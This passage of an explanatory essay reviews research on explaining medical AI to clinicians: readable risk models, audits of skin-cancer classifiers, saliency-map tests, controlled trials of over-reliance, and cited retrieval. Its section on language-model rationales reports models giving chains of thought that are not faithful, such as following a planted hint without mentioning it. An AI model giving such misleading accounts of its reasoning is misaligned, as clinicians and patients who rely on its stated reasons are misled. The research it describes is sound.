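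The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthma patients. But the team rejected the networks because nobody could tell what other patterns of this kind they had learned, Caruana and colleagues explain.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on one of the original datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. It has this form:

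log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Log-odds express a probability on a scale where 0 means 50% and about −2.2 means 10%. The constant β₀ sets the average risk. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a small heat map for a pair of features. A doctor can look at every curve, and the contributions for a single patient add up. Because the curves and heat maps are the model itself, there is no separate explanation that could be unfaithful to it.

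The model lost little or no accuracy by being readable. It scored 0.857 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is hard to read, scored 0.846. Caruana and colleagues could see the asthma pattern in the model and could remove it by deleting one term or redrawing its graph. They also noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death. The earlier project had missed both patterns. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more intensive care.

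The asthma example is a strong argument for explanation because an ordinary accuracy test would not have found the fault. Asthma patients in the test data had received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so a model that rated them as low-risk would have scored well, and correcting the fault might even have lowered the model's score.

People can still miss errors when they read a model. They noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what doctors know, but a false pattern that fits doctors' expectations could go unnoticed. A model can also be too large to read in full. Caruana and colleagues built a second model from 3,956 features to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. Rather than present all of it, they showed the six largest contributions for each of three patients. For one patient, whose predicted chance of returning was 93%, the top four were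 all counts of previous hospital stays. A doctor can see from this why the score is high, but the thousands of curves left out could include another misleading pattern like the asthma rule.

### An audit of skin-cancer software

Nobody can draw a readable curve for each pixel of a photograph. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), instead used counterfactuals to examine five classifiers, including two consumer smartphone apps, that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless look-alikes.

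For each classifier, the researchers trained image generators to turn a photograph into two versions, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. They penalised changes that did not affect the classifier's output. Two dermatologists, who did not know which version was which, independently reviewed thousands of pairs. For each pair, they chose the picture that looked more like melanoma, then listed the differences in their own words. A feature that kept appearing in the malignant versions probably pushed the classifier towards "malignant".

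Much of what DeGrave and colleagues found was reassuring. Nearly all the classifiers treated darker pigment in the mole as a sign of cancer, as dermatologists do, and the one exception had never been trained on that type of image. But the classifiers also responded to the skin around the mole, including its texture, its hair and how pink it looked. To confirm the effect of pinkness, the researchers digitally changed the tint of 20,260 images. Making the images pinker led one classifier to give more benign outputs and another to give more malignant ones. Room lighting could therefore affect whether an app warns someone about a mole.

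One classifier, trained only on images of light skin, was especially likely to treat darker surrounding skin as a sign of malignancy. The generated pictures could not show whether the cause was skin tone itself or shadow and camera settings, but either would be worrying for patients with dark skin.

Saliency maps would probably have missed most of this. A pink tint covers the whole picture, and a map centred on the mole looks right whether the classifier responded to the mole's shape or colour. Su-In Lee, who co-led the study, told the university's news service that saliency maps are sufficient for many uses but do not suit dermatology, where relevant features overlap (Allen School, *More than skin deep*, 2024).

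The dermatologists in the audit could record only differences they could see and describe, so they would have missed any pattern that affected the software's output but was invisible to people.

### Judging one patient

The people who found the asthma rule and the pink tint were examining a model across many patients, with time to investigate and the power to change or reject it. The emergency doctor has one patient and one heat map, and can't retrain the model. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam based their argument in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) on this difference. In Cinà and colleagues' summary, explanation techniques can help people understand a model in general but not judge a single output. People often can't tell whether the explanation of an individual case makes sense, so they rely on intuition that they have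 no good reason to trust.

With Mrs Adler, the doctor sees colour over the base of the right lung and recognises a patch that could be pneumonia. The map shows only where the influential pixels are. The doctor has supplied the reason, and can easily assume that the software recognised the same thing. Babic and colleagues made a related argument in *Science* in 2021. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports their term for the result, "ersatz understanding", a false impression of having understood the model. This impression is most harmful when a clinician suspects an error and is deciding whether to accept the software's label, because the map seems to be separate evidence for the label even though it comes from the same network.

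Tests of saliency maps support some of this criticism. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the hottest region of each map and checked whether it fitted the object in an everyday photograph. In 56.5% of the images, the network named the wrong object or the box did not fit. The network named the wrong object in 30.4% of the images, so when it named the right one, the box failed to fit the object in more than a third of cases. The other methods they tested on the same network did worse.

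A map with a misplaced box may still be faithful. The network may have recognised a boat by the water around it, and the map would then be correct to highlight the water. Researchers can test faithfulness more directly by scrambling the values that the network learned in training. If the map hardly changes, it cannot have been showing what the network had learned. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun et al., 2021) applied this test and several others to eight saliency methods on chest X-rays. Every method failed at least one.

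In the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), who include Ghassemi, argue that explanations produced after the fact by a second, simpler model or by estimates of how much each input mattered are flawed in principle. If such an explanation matched the original model completely, it would be as good as the model itself, and the original would no longer be a black box. If it doesn't match completely, it misrepresents the model in some respect, and the user doesn't know which. The researchers accept that these techniques help developers find faults, but for users they would rather have experts verify a system's outputs.

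This argument proves that such explanations are incomplete, but they can still be useful, because an explanation that leaves out nearly everything can include the one fact a clinician needs. For example, the entry "lactate 12" describes a sepsis model very poorly, but it is enough for a nurse to find a typing error.

Cinà and colleagues defend explanation on similar grounds. They accept that a highlighted area of an image may mean something different to the model than to the doctor, but point out that variables in hospital records, such as body mass index and glucose, have clear meanings. If an explanation singles these out, a clinician can consider whether the output makes sense for the patient. They add that clinicians already weigh conflicting evidence, such as a scan that suggests infection and blood tests that do not, and can treat a machine explanation as one more item. A clinician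 who reports something odd in a single case may also help uncover a fault that affects many patients.

Another objection is that medicine accepts drugs whose mechanisms nobody understands if trials show they work. McCoy and colleagues made this case for AI in 2021. Cinà and colleagues reply that hospitals allow only specialists to operate X-ray machines, because complicated devices can fail in ways that the user has to recognise. They add that explanations can complement trials, since developers can use them to discard an implausible model before a trial begins. The asthma rule supports this second point, because a hospital relying on a trial alone would have had to send asthma patients home with pneumonia to discover the fault.

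Defenders of machine explanations are right that they are useful to developers, and Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam did not dispute that use. At the bedside, the defenders' argument is strongest for wrong or missing inputs in the record, because a clinician can compare the record with the patient. The argument is much weaker for images, and the defenders do not show how a clinician would detect a plausible but false association from one case.

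### Written reasons from language models

An LLM rationale is a written account of the reasons an LLM gives for its answer. The model generates text one fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on the text before it. Reasons that the model writes before its answer, known as a chain of thought, can therefore influence that answer. Reasons written after the answer may still be good ones, but they cannot have influenced it, so they are not a record of how the model reached it.

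The clinician may not see the model's full chain of reasoning. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) points out that products often display a summary written by a smaller model, or just a label such as "analysing".

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought by altering the chain. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi and colleagues had commercial LLMs answer 100 multiple-choice medical exam questions from MedQA and produce a chain of reasoning steps for each. The researchers then blanked out one step at a time, ran the model again and counted the step as causal if the answer changed. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), only about 10% of the steps were causal. Blanking out a step improved the answers about as often as it harmed them,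 which would be unexpected if the answers depended on those steps.

The 10% figure probably understates how much the reasoning as a whole affects the answer. If two steps each support the right answer, removing either one alone changes nothing, even though removing both might. Shapley values account for this by testing every combination of factors, which would take a lot of computation for a long chain of thought. The test was also small and used only multiple-choice questions, and the reasoning may work differently when a doctor asks an open question about a patient.

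Other tests change the question instead. In the same study, Afolabi and colleagues planted hints in the questions and tested whether the position of the answers affected the model's choice. If a model switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, the reader gets a medical justification for a choice that had another cause. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* describes a method that deletes a medical concept the model cited and checks whether the answer changes. If an assistant cites the patient's kidney function as its reason for choosing an antibiotic, but recommends the same drug and dose when the kidney results are missing, the stated reason was probably not decisive. According to the paper, accuracy, consistency and agreement between models should not be treated as signs of faithfulness, since a model can reach the right answer every time and still give the wrong reason.

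*Position, Not Provenance* (2026) describes a further test for models that take both images and text. The test edits a clinical detail in the model's own reasoning, feeds the edited version back and checks whether the answer changes to match. A changed answer may only show that the model defers to whatever text it receives, so the test also labels the same edit as coming from different sources, including a senior radiologist's note and a medical student's, to distinguish reasoning from deference.

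Researchers do not yet agree on how much such tests prove. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) takes the sceptical position in its title, but it also cites a reply arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a planted hint. The reply has a point, because any short account leaves things out, and the reasons it does give may have influenced the answer. For a clinician, though, the omission can be dangerous. If the assistant chose a drug mainly because the doctor's question mentioned it, and the rationale cites only guidelines, the doctor will mistake a repetition of their own idea for independent support.

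Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking models to give users reasons for their outputs. They argue that step-by-step text resembles human thought, which makes it easier to treat the system as an expert and defer to it. Their argument is mainly conceptual, and they say that such text does not necessarily increase deference.

A ban on rationales would also remove some chances to catch errors. Suppose the assistant writes that Mrs Adler has no recorded drug allergies and that a penicillin is therefore suitable. The doctor who heard about her swollen throat can see at once that the first part is wrong. This check works whether or not that statement influenced the recommendation, because the doctor is comparing a stated fact with the patient. Faithfulness matters when the doctor wants to know whether the assistant took the allergy into account. The rationale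 is poor evidence of that, and it is better to add the allergy to the note and ask again.

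## Whether machine explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice

A list of the factors behind a model's output can expose a mistyped lactate value, and a heat map that highlights areas outside the lungs can show that the model responded to the wrong thing. Clinicians could use either explanation to catch an error, but testing whether they do requires experiments with a particular design.

### The design that answers the question

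To test whether machine explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice, researchers have to randomly assign some clinicians to see the AI's prediction alone and others to see the same prediction with an explanation. If they compared clinicians who saw a prediction and explanation with clinicians who had no AI, they would mix the effect of the explanation with the effect of the prediction. Some of the predictions also have to be wrong so that clinicians have wrong advice to reject.

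Studies have to report results separately for cases where the AI's advice was right and cases where it was wrong. Suppose an explanation raises clinicians' accuracy by 5 percentage points when the AI is right and lowers it by 20 points when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, clinicians gain 4.5 right answers and lose 2, so overall accuracy rises by 2.5 points. If a paper reported only this figure, the explanation would look like a success, even though clinicians who saw it caught fewer of the AI's errors.

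To test how clinicians respond to wrong advice, researchers can plant it, as in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography study and Qazi and colleagues' trial of physicians trained to use LLMs. They can also deliberately build a faulty model, or pick real cases that a model got wrong. Using real cases is more realistic, but the errors tend to involve unusual patients, whose cases people may also find hard. The fairest test therefore gives everyone the same wrong advice and compares people who saw the explanation with people who did not.

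### Heat maps that exposed a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, came close to this design with a problem much like Mrs Adler's. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray for each. The clinicians judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways.

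Each clinician judged two cases without AI and six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The heat maps exposed the bias. For patients over 80, for example, they highlighted areas of low bone density, which is associated with age but unrelated to pneumonia.

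Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Source of the predictions | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not (the figures in the table are rounded). The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heat maps may have done slight harm or recovered more than half of the loss. Even at the favourable end of that range, clinicians would have done about 4 points worse than with no AI.

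The result is discouraging because the heat maps in this trial did show the fault. Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, told the university that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A doctor who sees colour over the ribs has to realise that thin bones suggest old age, work out that the model has used age as a substitute for signs of disease, and then set the prediction aside. Even then, the doctor is left with their own judgement, which was right about three times in four in this trial.

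Comparing models is a slightly imprecise way to compare right and wrong advice, because a standard model can be wrong, and a model that diagnoses pneumonia in every old patient will be right about those who have it. The harm from wrong predictions alone could therefore be larger than 11.3 points. Jabbour and colleagues point out that regulators had called for explanations to limit the damage from faulty models before anyone had established that explanations do this.

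### Written reasons and the general public

Heat maps leave the reader to work out why the highlighted area matters, while an LLM rationale gives a reason, which might make an error easier to spot or easier to believe. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of explanation on skin photographs in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the main figures from the journal version, and they match those in the preprint.

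In one of the two experiments, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs of moles and decided whether each mole was a melanoma or harmless. The researchers trained an AI classifier and chose the photographs so that everyone received ten right predictions and two wrong ones. They randomly assigned each person to one of four displays. One showed only the prediction and the model's confidence. The others added a Grad-CAM heat map, a set of similar images with the same label, or an LLM rationale.

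Participants were right 69.7% of the time on their own and 75.8% of the time with AI. The table shows the change in accuracy for each display, in percentage points.

| Display | All cases | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With LLM rationale | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

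The LLM rationale has the best result in the first column and the worst in the last. The four displays rank in the same order by how much right advice helped and how much wrong advice harmed. This is what we would expect if the explanations made people more willing to follow the AI but no better at judging when they should.

The evidence that rationales made lay people follow the AI more closely is better than the evidence that they made wrong advice more harmful. Xu and colleagues found that rationales significantly widened the gap between people's results with right advice and with wrong advice (P = .032). After adjustment, wrong advice lowered people's results by about 6 points more with a rationale than with a bare prediction, but a difference of that size could be due to chance (P = .108).

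The researchers sent each photograph to GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, with the classifier's label and an instruction to explain the reason for that diagnosis. They gave it no option to mark the label as wrong. When the classifier mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, the rationale was that one half of the mole did not match the other. This was more or less true, and asymmetry is a recognised warning sign. According to Xu and colleagues, the rationales rarely contained invented signs, but they often cited criteria that were only partly present or hard to see.

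Checking such a rationale against the photograph would therefore not reliably expose the error. Mrs Adler's doctor, by contrast, could tell that the assistant's claim about her allergies was false. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have made the rationales sound confident. A rationale that also listed the signs against the diagnosis might have affected people differently, but none of the four displays included one.

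Lay people were also poor judges of how good a rationale was. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness, with only fair to moderate agreement. When the AI was right, poor rationales still raised accuracy more than poor heat maps or poorly chosen images did. When the AI was wrong, people's confidence matched their accuracy less well if they had read a rationale. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a doctor may then have to find the right diagnosis and also talk the patient out of a wrong one.

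Nearly all of the average gain came from harmless moles, on which accuracy rose by 11.1 points, so the AI mainly helped people avoid false alarms. Accuracy on melanomas rose by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.

### Why the physicians seemed resistant

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians, who had six years' experience on average, the harder task of diagnosing rashes and other skin conditions from photographs. The physicians entered up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Unaided, the physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases.

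Bare predictions raised that figure by 25.8 points, heat maps by 21.6, similar images by 21.0 and LLM rationales by 17.7. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best with a prediction and no explanation. Bare predictions did produce the largest average gain, but their 8.1-point lead over rationales was not significant. The preprint gives the P value as .268 in one place and .205 in another, both well above the usual threshold of .05.

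Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the AI's errors. Orson Xu, the study's lead author, explains in Zewe's article that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, whereas non-experts may use the explanation to form an opinion.

This is plausible, but the physicians had very little accuracy to lose. Each saw an average of 2.5 wrong predictions, or about 380 in total. If they would have been right unaided in 11.5% of those cases, the AI could have turned only about 44 right answers into wrong ones, or 11 for each display. In the other cases, a physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would have deferred to the AI without changing the score. With so few right answers to lose, the experiment can't give a reliable figure for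 relative self-reliance (RSR).

The answer format may also have protected the physicians. Lay people had only two options, so anyone who followed a wrong prediction answered wrongly. Physicians could list the AI's diagnosis second or third and keep their own first. Many seem to have done something like this, because the share of cases with the correct diagnosis anywhere in the list rose by 43.5 points with AI, about twice the rise in correct first choices. This habit limits the harm of wrong advice, but it also reduces the benefit of right advice. The physicians were not very selective in their caution, since their first choice with AI was right in only about a third of cases, while the AI was right in nearly four-fifths.

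Physicians who read rationales were better at judging when they were right, a benefit the lay people did not get. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.494, compared with 0.084 without AI, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The improvement held even when the AI was wrong. This could be valuable in a hospital, because a doctor who feels unsure about a wrong diagnosis has a reason to ask a colleague. But only about a quarter of the 153 physicians saw rationales, and the researchers made many comparisons, so the result needs repeating.

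### Were the medical students more deferential?

Xu and colleagues note that the two experiments can't be compared directly because the tasks were so different. To separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty, they also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They defined deferential participants as those who never answered correctly when the AI was wrong. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students after adjustment (P = .037), and 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease (P = .005).

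This comparison is fairer because everyone did the same task, but its definition of deference can include physicians who ignored the AI. If a physician ignored the AI completely and was right in 11.5% of cases, the chance of being wrong on both of two cases with wrong predictions would be 0.885 × 0.885, or 78%. With three such cases, the chance of being wrong on all of them would be 69%. Most physicians with that accuracy would therefore count as deferential even if they paid no attention to the AI. The lower share among physicians may mean only that they knew more dermatology and got more of the hard cases right by themselves.

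The same problem affects another finding. Lay people who met the definition had been less accurate before they saw the AI, at 65.8% against 72.5% for everyone else. Xu and colleagues warn that the people who most need help are the most easily misled. They may well be right, but people who often make mistakes are also more likely to make one on the two photographs that the AI got wrong, whether or not they follow its advice. The definition works better for lay people than for physicians, since someone who is right 70% of the time would get both photographs wrong by chance only 9% of the time.

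### Whether it mattered who answered first

Half of the participants worked in human-first order. They recorded a judgement before they saw the AI's and could then revise it. The other half saw the AI's output first, gave an answer, and then reviewed that answer with the output hidden.

Final accuracy was almost the same whether or not the AI came first, differing by 0.5 points for lay people (P = .650) and 2.0 points for physicians (P = .572). The order did seem to affect how many people deferred. When the AI came first, the share of lay people who deferred was 8.4 points higher on average, although this difference was not significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with LLM rationales.

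According to Columbia DBMI's article, the order mattered almost as much as who was using the tool. The figures for physicians are too weak to support that. If the eight combinations of display and order were roughly equal in size, each had about 19 physicians, so a difference of 19 points is fewer than four people. The difference also depends on the flawed definition of deference.

The order could still do harm even though accuracy was equal. Someone who sees the AI first may accept more of its right answers and more of its wrong ones, and because the AI was usually right, the extra correct answers could offset the extra errors. According to the preprint's abstract, outcomes were worse for both groups when the AI came first and was wrong. This is the comparison that matters for catching errors, but it is also the least precise, because each person saw only two or three wrong predictions.

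### Studies in which explanations helped

The most encouraging results come from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda and colleagues, 2024), which tested a system whose explanations closely matched those dermatologists give. Dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses with this system than with a conventional AI, and they trusted it more. Xu and colleagues cite the study as finding no significant difference in accuracy. More confidence without more accuracy is not obviously an improvement, because a doctor who is surer of a wrong diagnosis is less likely to reconsider it.

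*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a later eye-tracking study, did find higher accuracy with explanations. It tested 76 dermatologists both with AI predictions alone and with explained predictions. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas they identified and the share of harmless moles they cleared, was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations (P = .013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 22 stayed the same and 20 got worse.

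This is evidence that a good explanation can help more than a prediction alone. But the average combines cases in which the AI was right with cases in which it was wrong, so we can't tell whether the dermatologists rejected more errors or accepted more correct advice, as the lay people did when they read LLM rationales. The 20 dermatologists who got worse, more than a quarter of the group, show that the same explanation can help some readers and hinder others.

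In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) showed chest X-rays to 220 physicians, most of them radiologists, with advice from a simulated AI. The advice came with either a mark on the relevant part of the image or similar images from past cases. When the advice was right, physicians were correct in 92.8% of cases with marks and 85.3% with past cases, and marks also saved them time. When it was wrong, they were correct in only about a quarter of cases with either kind of explanation (23.6% with marks and 26.1% with past cases). Since every physician saw some explanation, the experiment can't show whether they would have done better or worse with the advice alone.

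*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared written explanations with saliency heat maps among 85 healthcare practitioners who read chest X-rays with an AI. Practitioners relied on the AI too much when given text alone, but adding a heat map to the text reduced this over-reliance. This fits the results for lay people in Xu and colleagues' study and suggests that clinical training does not fully protect people from persuasive text.

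*Fool Me Once?* also varied the quality of the explanations. Their usefulness depended on how much correct information they contained and whether that matched the correctness of the advice. A wrong diagnosis is easier to reject when its explanation contains a visible error, such as placing fluid on the left when it is on the right, than when the explanation describes the image accurately. Improving all explanations could therefore remove a useful warning sign, unless the explanations for wrong answers remain visibly worse than those for right ones.

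### Why the results differ

Xu and colleagues prefer expertise as the explanation for the contrast between lay people and physicians, but this is hard to reconcile with the other experiments. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial treat respiratory failure as part of their job, yet biased predictions still lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Wrong advice also misled very experienced radiologists in the mammography study and physicians with 20 hours of training on LLMs.

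Task difficulty fits the pattern at least as well as expertise does. Lay people who were right about 70% of the time without AI lost 14.6 percentage points of accuracy to wrong predictions shown without explanations. Hospital clinicians who were right 73% of the time lost 11.3 points to biased ones. Primary care physicians who were right 11.5% of the time lost almost nothing. People who are rarely right on their own have few right answers to lose, so a very hard task makes everyone look resistant to wrong advice. Expertise may still offer some protection. A better test would match the difficulty of the cases so that experts and novices started with a similar share of right answers, then count how many of those answers each group abandoned.

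The type of explanation seems to matter too. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial and the experiment with lay people, heat maps changed the effect of wrong advice by only a point or two compared with predictions alone. Written reasons had larger effects, at least on lay people, and in *Fool Me Once?* they increased over-reliance among clinicians. Xu and colleagues suggest that a reader told of an "irregular border" may look again at an ambiguous edge and see it as irregular. If so, the written reason interferes with the reader's own view of the evidence, which a care team needs first to catch an error.

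The experiments also differed in how often the AI was wrong. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, three of the six AI predictions each clinician saw came from biased models. Lay people in the skin study received wrong predictions in a sixth of cases. Frequent errors might make clinicians more careful, in which case a hospital tool that is rarely wrong could mislead them more when it does fail. But the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial followed biased predictions despite seeing them so often. They may not have noticed that anything was wrong, since in a hard case a prediction can conflict with what they see of the patient and still not look strange.

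A less accurate AI can also widen the gap in diagnostic accuracy between light and dark skin, which an overall average conceals. Xu and colleagues trained their classifier to perform similarly on both, and with its help the gap among lay people shrank from 3.2 points to 1.7. They compare this with an earlier study by Groh and colleagues, in which the gap among primary care physicians narrowed with a tool that was 84% accurate but widened with one that was 47% accurate. Physicians may have been more willing to accept wrong suggestions on dark skin, where they found diagnosis harder.

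The AI's error rate matters for another reason, which has nothing to do with how alert people are. It determines whether an explanation appears to work. In the skin study, replacing a bare prediction with an LLM rationale added 4.8 points to lay people's accuracy when the AI was right and took away a further 6.5 points when it was wrong. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the rationale raises average accuracy whenever:

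4.8 × p > 6.5 × (1 − p)

This is true for any AI that is right more than about 58% of the time. The classifier in the study was right in ten cases out of twelve, and the average gain from the rationale was 2.9 points. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, the gain would be 4.2 points if people reacted to right and wrong predictions as they did in the study.

If a manager compared average accuracy with and without rationales, almost any AI system accurate enough for a hospital to buy would show an improvement, and more accurate versions would show a larger one. But with every version, people who read the rationales would be more likely to accept its remaining errors.

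## Showing clinicians sources and limits they can check

The written reasons in Xu and colleagues' skin study were hard to check against a photograph, whereas Mrs Adler's doctor could see at once that "no recorded drug allergies" was wrong. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that this difference accounts for much of the conflict between studies of AI explanations. They say an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer with less effort than working it out from scratch.

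In Fok and Weld's main example, an AI claims that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze or take the claim on trust. If the AI draws a path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. This check works whether or not the AI found its answer that way, so Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than ease of checking when someone has a single decision to make. But if the path does cross a wall, the person learns only that the path is wrong, because the maze may have another way out.

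Fok and Weld sorted 29 published experiments by whether the AI's explanation let people verify its answer. In the five where it did, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In 21 of the others, they did not. In the remaining three, they did, but a prediction with a confidence score also worked, so the explanation may have added nothing. This pattern may partly reflect hindsight, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. The five successes also involved mazes and quiz or reading questions, not patients.

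In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people reject wrong AI answers. They ran five maze experiments with 731 participants and a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. In hard mazes, where checking a path took much less effort than finding one, explanations reduced this over-reliance. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to read and when a right answer earned them more money. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is partly a choice about whether checking is worth the effort. If so, making AI answers quicker to check will help busy doctors catch errors more than telling them to be careful.

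Checking statements against patient records can be slow. In *VeriFact* (2025), a fact-checking study, 25 clinicians compared 13,290 statements with patient records. Three clinicians checked each statement, which took 1,618 hours in total, or about 2.4 minutes per check. At that speed, a doctor whose AI assistant makes one wrong statement in 50 would spend about two hours checking for every error found. At ten seconds per check, the doctor would spend about eight minutes.

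### A guideline, a record and a heat map

If the assistant recommends an antibiotic for Mrs Adler and quotes the relevant sentence of the hospital's guideline, the doctor can read that sentence in seconds instead of spending perhaps several minutes finding it. A vague reference saves much less time. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), which promotes its authors' own alternative, estimates that tracing a reference with only an author and year takes two to five minutes.

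The quotation shows what the guideline recommends for pneumonia, but not that Mrs Adler has pneumonia. Fok and Weld make a similar distinction using two examples of highlighted text. A highlighted sentence about Einstein's birthplace is enough to confirm where he was born, if the source is reliable, but a reader can't tell from highlighted praise whether a film review is favourable, because the critic may later condemn the film.

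A passage from the patient's own record can also be quick to check. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) tested a display that lets clinicians click on a sentence in an AI summary to open the original note at the matching line. Forty-six medical students and doctors tried it on invented records and rated its usability 86 out of 100 on average. The study did not measure whether they caught errors. At least one author is affiliated with a company, Abstractive Health. The software chose each line by its similarity to the summary sentence and labelled close matches "verified". But a line can resemble a sentence and still contradict it, as "allergic to penicillin" and "not allergic to penicillin" do, so the clinician still has to read it.

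Duke University's health system makes large-scale use of Scout, an LLM tool that answers questions about an individual patient's record and links every claim to the note or result behind it. According to Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, clinicians in a randomised trial finished tasks 37.6% faster with Scout, and their work was no less accurate by the trial's criteria. A manual review of 187 of Scout's claims found nothing invented. Scout doesn't diagnose or recommend treatment, so it handles only questions that a record can answer. The trial is good evidence that cited search saves time, but Scout makes so few false claims that clinicians had little chance to show whether they would catch one. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, however, found no significant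 time saving from summaries with checkable sources, although all the physicians said they would probably use them.

The heat map on Mrs Adler's X-ray doesn't give the doctor a path or a sentence to check. Colour outside the lungs can cast doubt on the label, but the label may still be right, and the doctor has to read the film from scratch to find out. This fits Jabbour and colleagues' trial, in which heat maps recovered little of the accuracy that clinicians lost to biased models.

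### How retrieval with citations works

An LLM can answer from patterns it learned in training, in which case any reference it gives may be misremembered or invented. Retrieval-augmented generation instead supplies the model with documents at the moment someone asks a question. CORA, a research system for skin disease that Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) describe in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, works as follows:

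1. Before anyone uses the system, software cuts the library into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For the test with physicians, the library held 72 European guidelines and a dermatology textbook.
2. When a question arrives, an LLM plans the search and may split the question into parts. The software converts the query into numbers too and fetches the 50 passages with the closest match.
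3. The LLM judges whether these passages contain enough to answer the question. If they don't, it rewrites the query to fill the gap and searches again, for up to three rounds in total.
4. A ranking program sorts everything found so far and keeps the best ten passages.
5. A second LLM receives the question and the ten passages, with instructions to answer from them alone and to list the ones it used.

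The model therefore generates the list of citations itself in the last step. Like any LLM rationale, the list may not match what produced the answer. The physician can still check the answer against the cited passage, which is what matters in Fok and Weld's argument.

A system like CORA needs a good library. CORA's search classified its material as sufficient for only 2,207 of 4,855 test questions (45.5%), and Chanda and colleagues based their comparisons on those questions. A hospital that installs such a system has to decide what staff will see when the material is classified as insufficient.

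### Wrong sources, misread sources and partial support

*Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026) breaks down the errors of a different retrieval system on medical exam questions by cause. In 35.9% of the errors, no relevant page appeared in the top 100 search results. In another 19.7%, the system found a relevant page but then filtered it out, and in 14.9%, a rewritten query drifted off topic. In the remaining 29.5%, the model had the right page but misinterpreted it. One person assigned the causes, so the percentages are approximate.

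A doctor who reads the cited passage can catch the assistant's misreading of it. Noticing that the search missed the best source is much harder, because the doctor sees only what the search found. For example, an assistant that cites a general pneumonia guideline but misses the hospital's own advice for patients with penicillin allergy can quote the guideline accurately and still make a dangerous recommendation.

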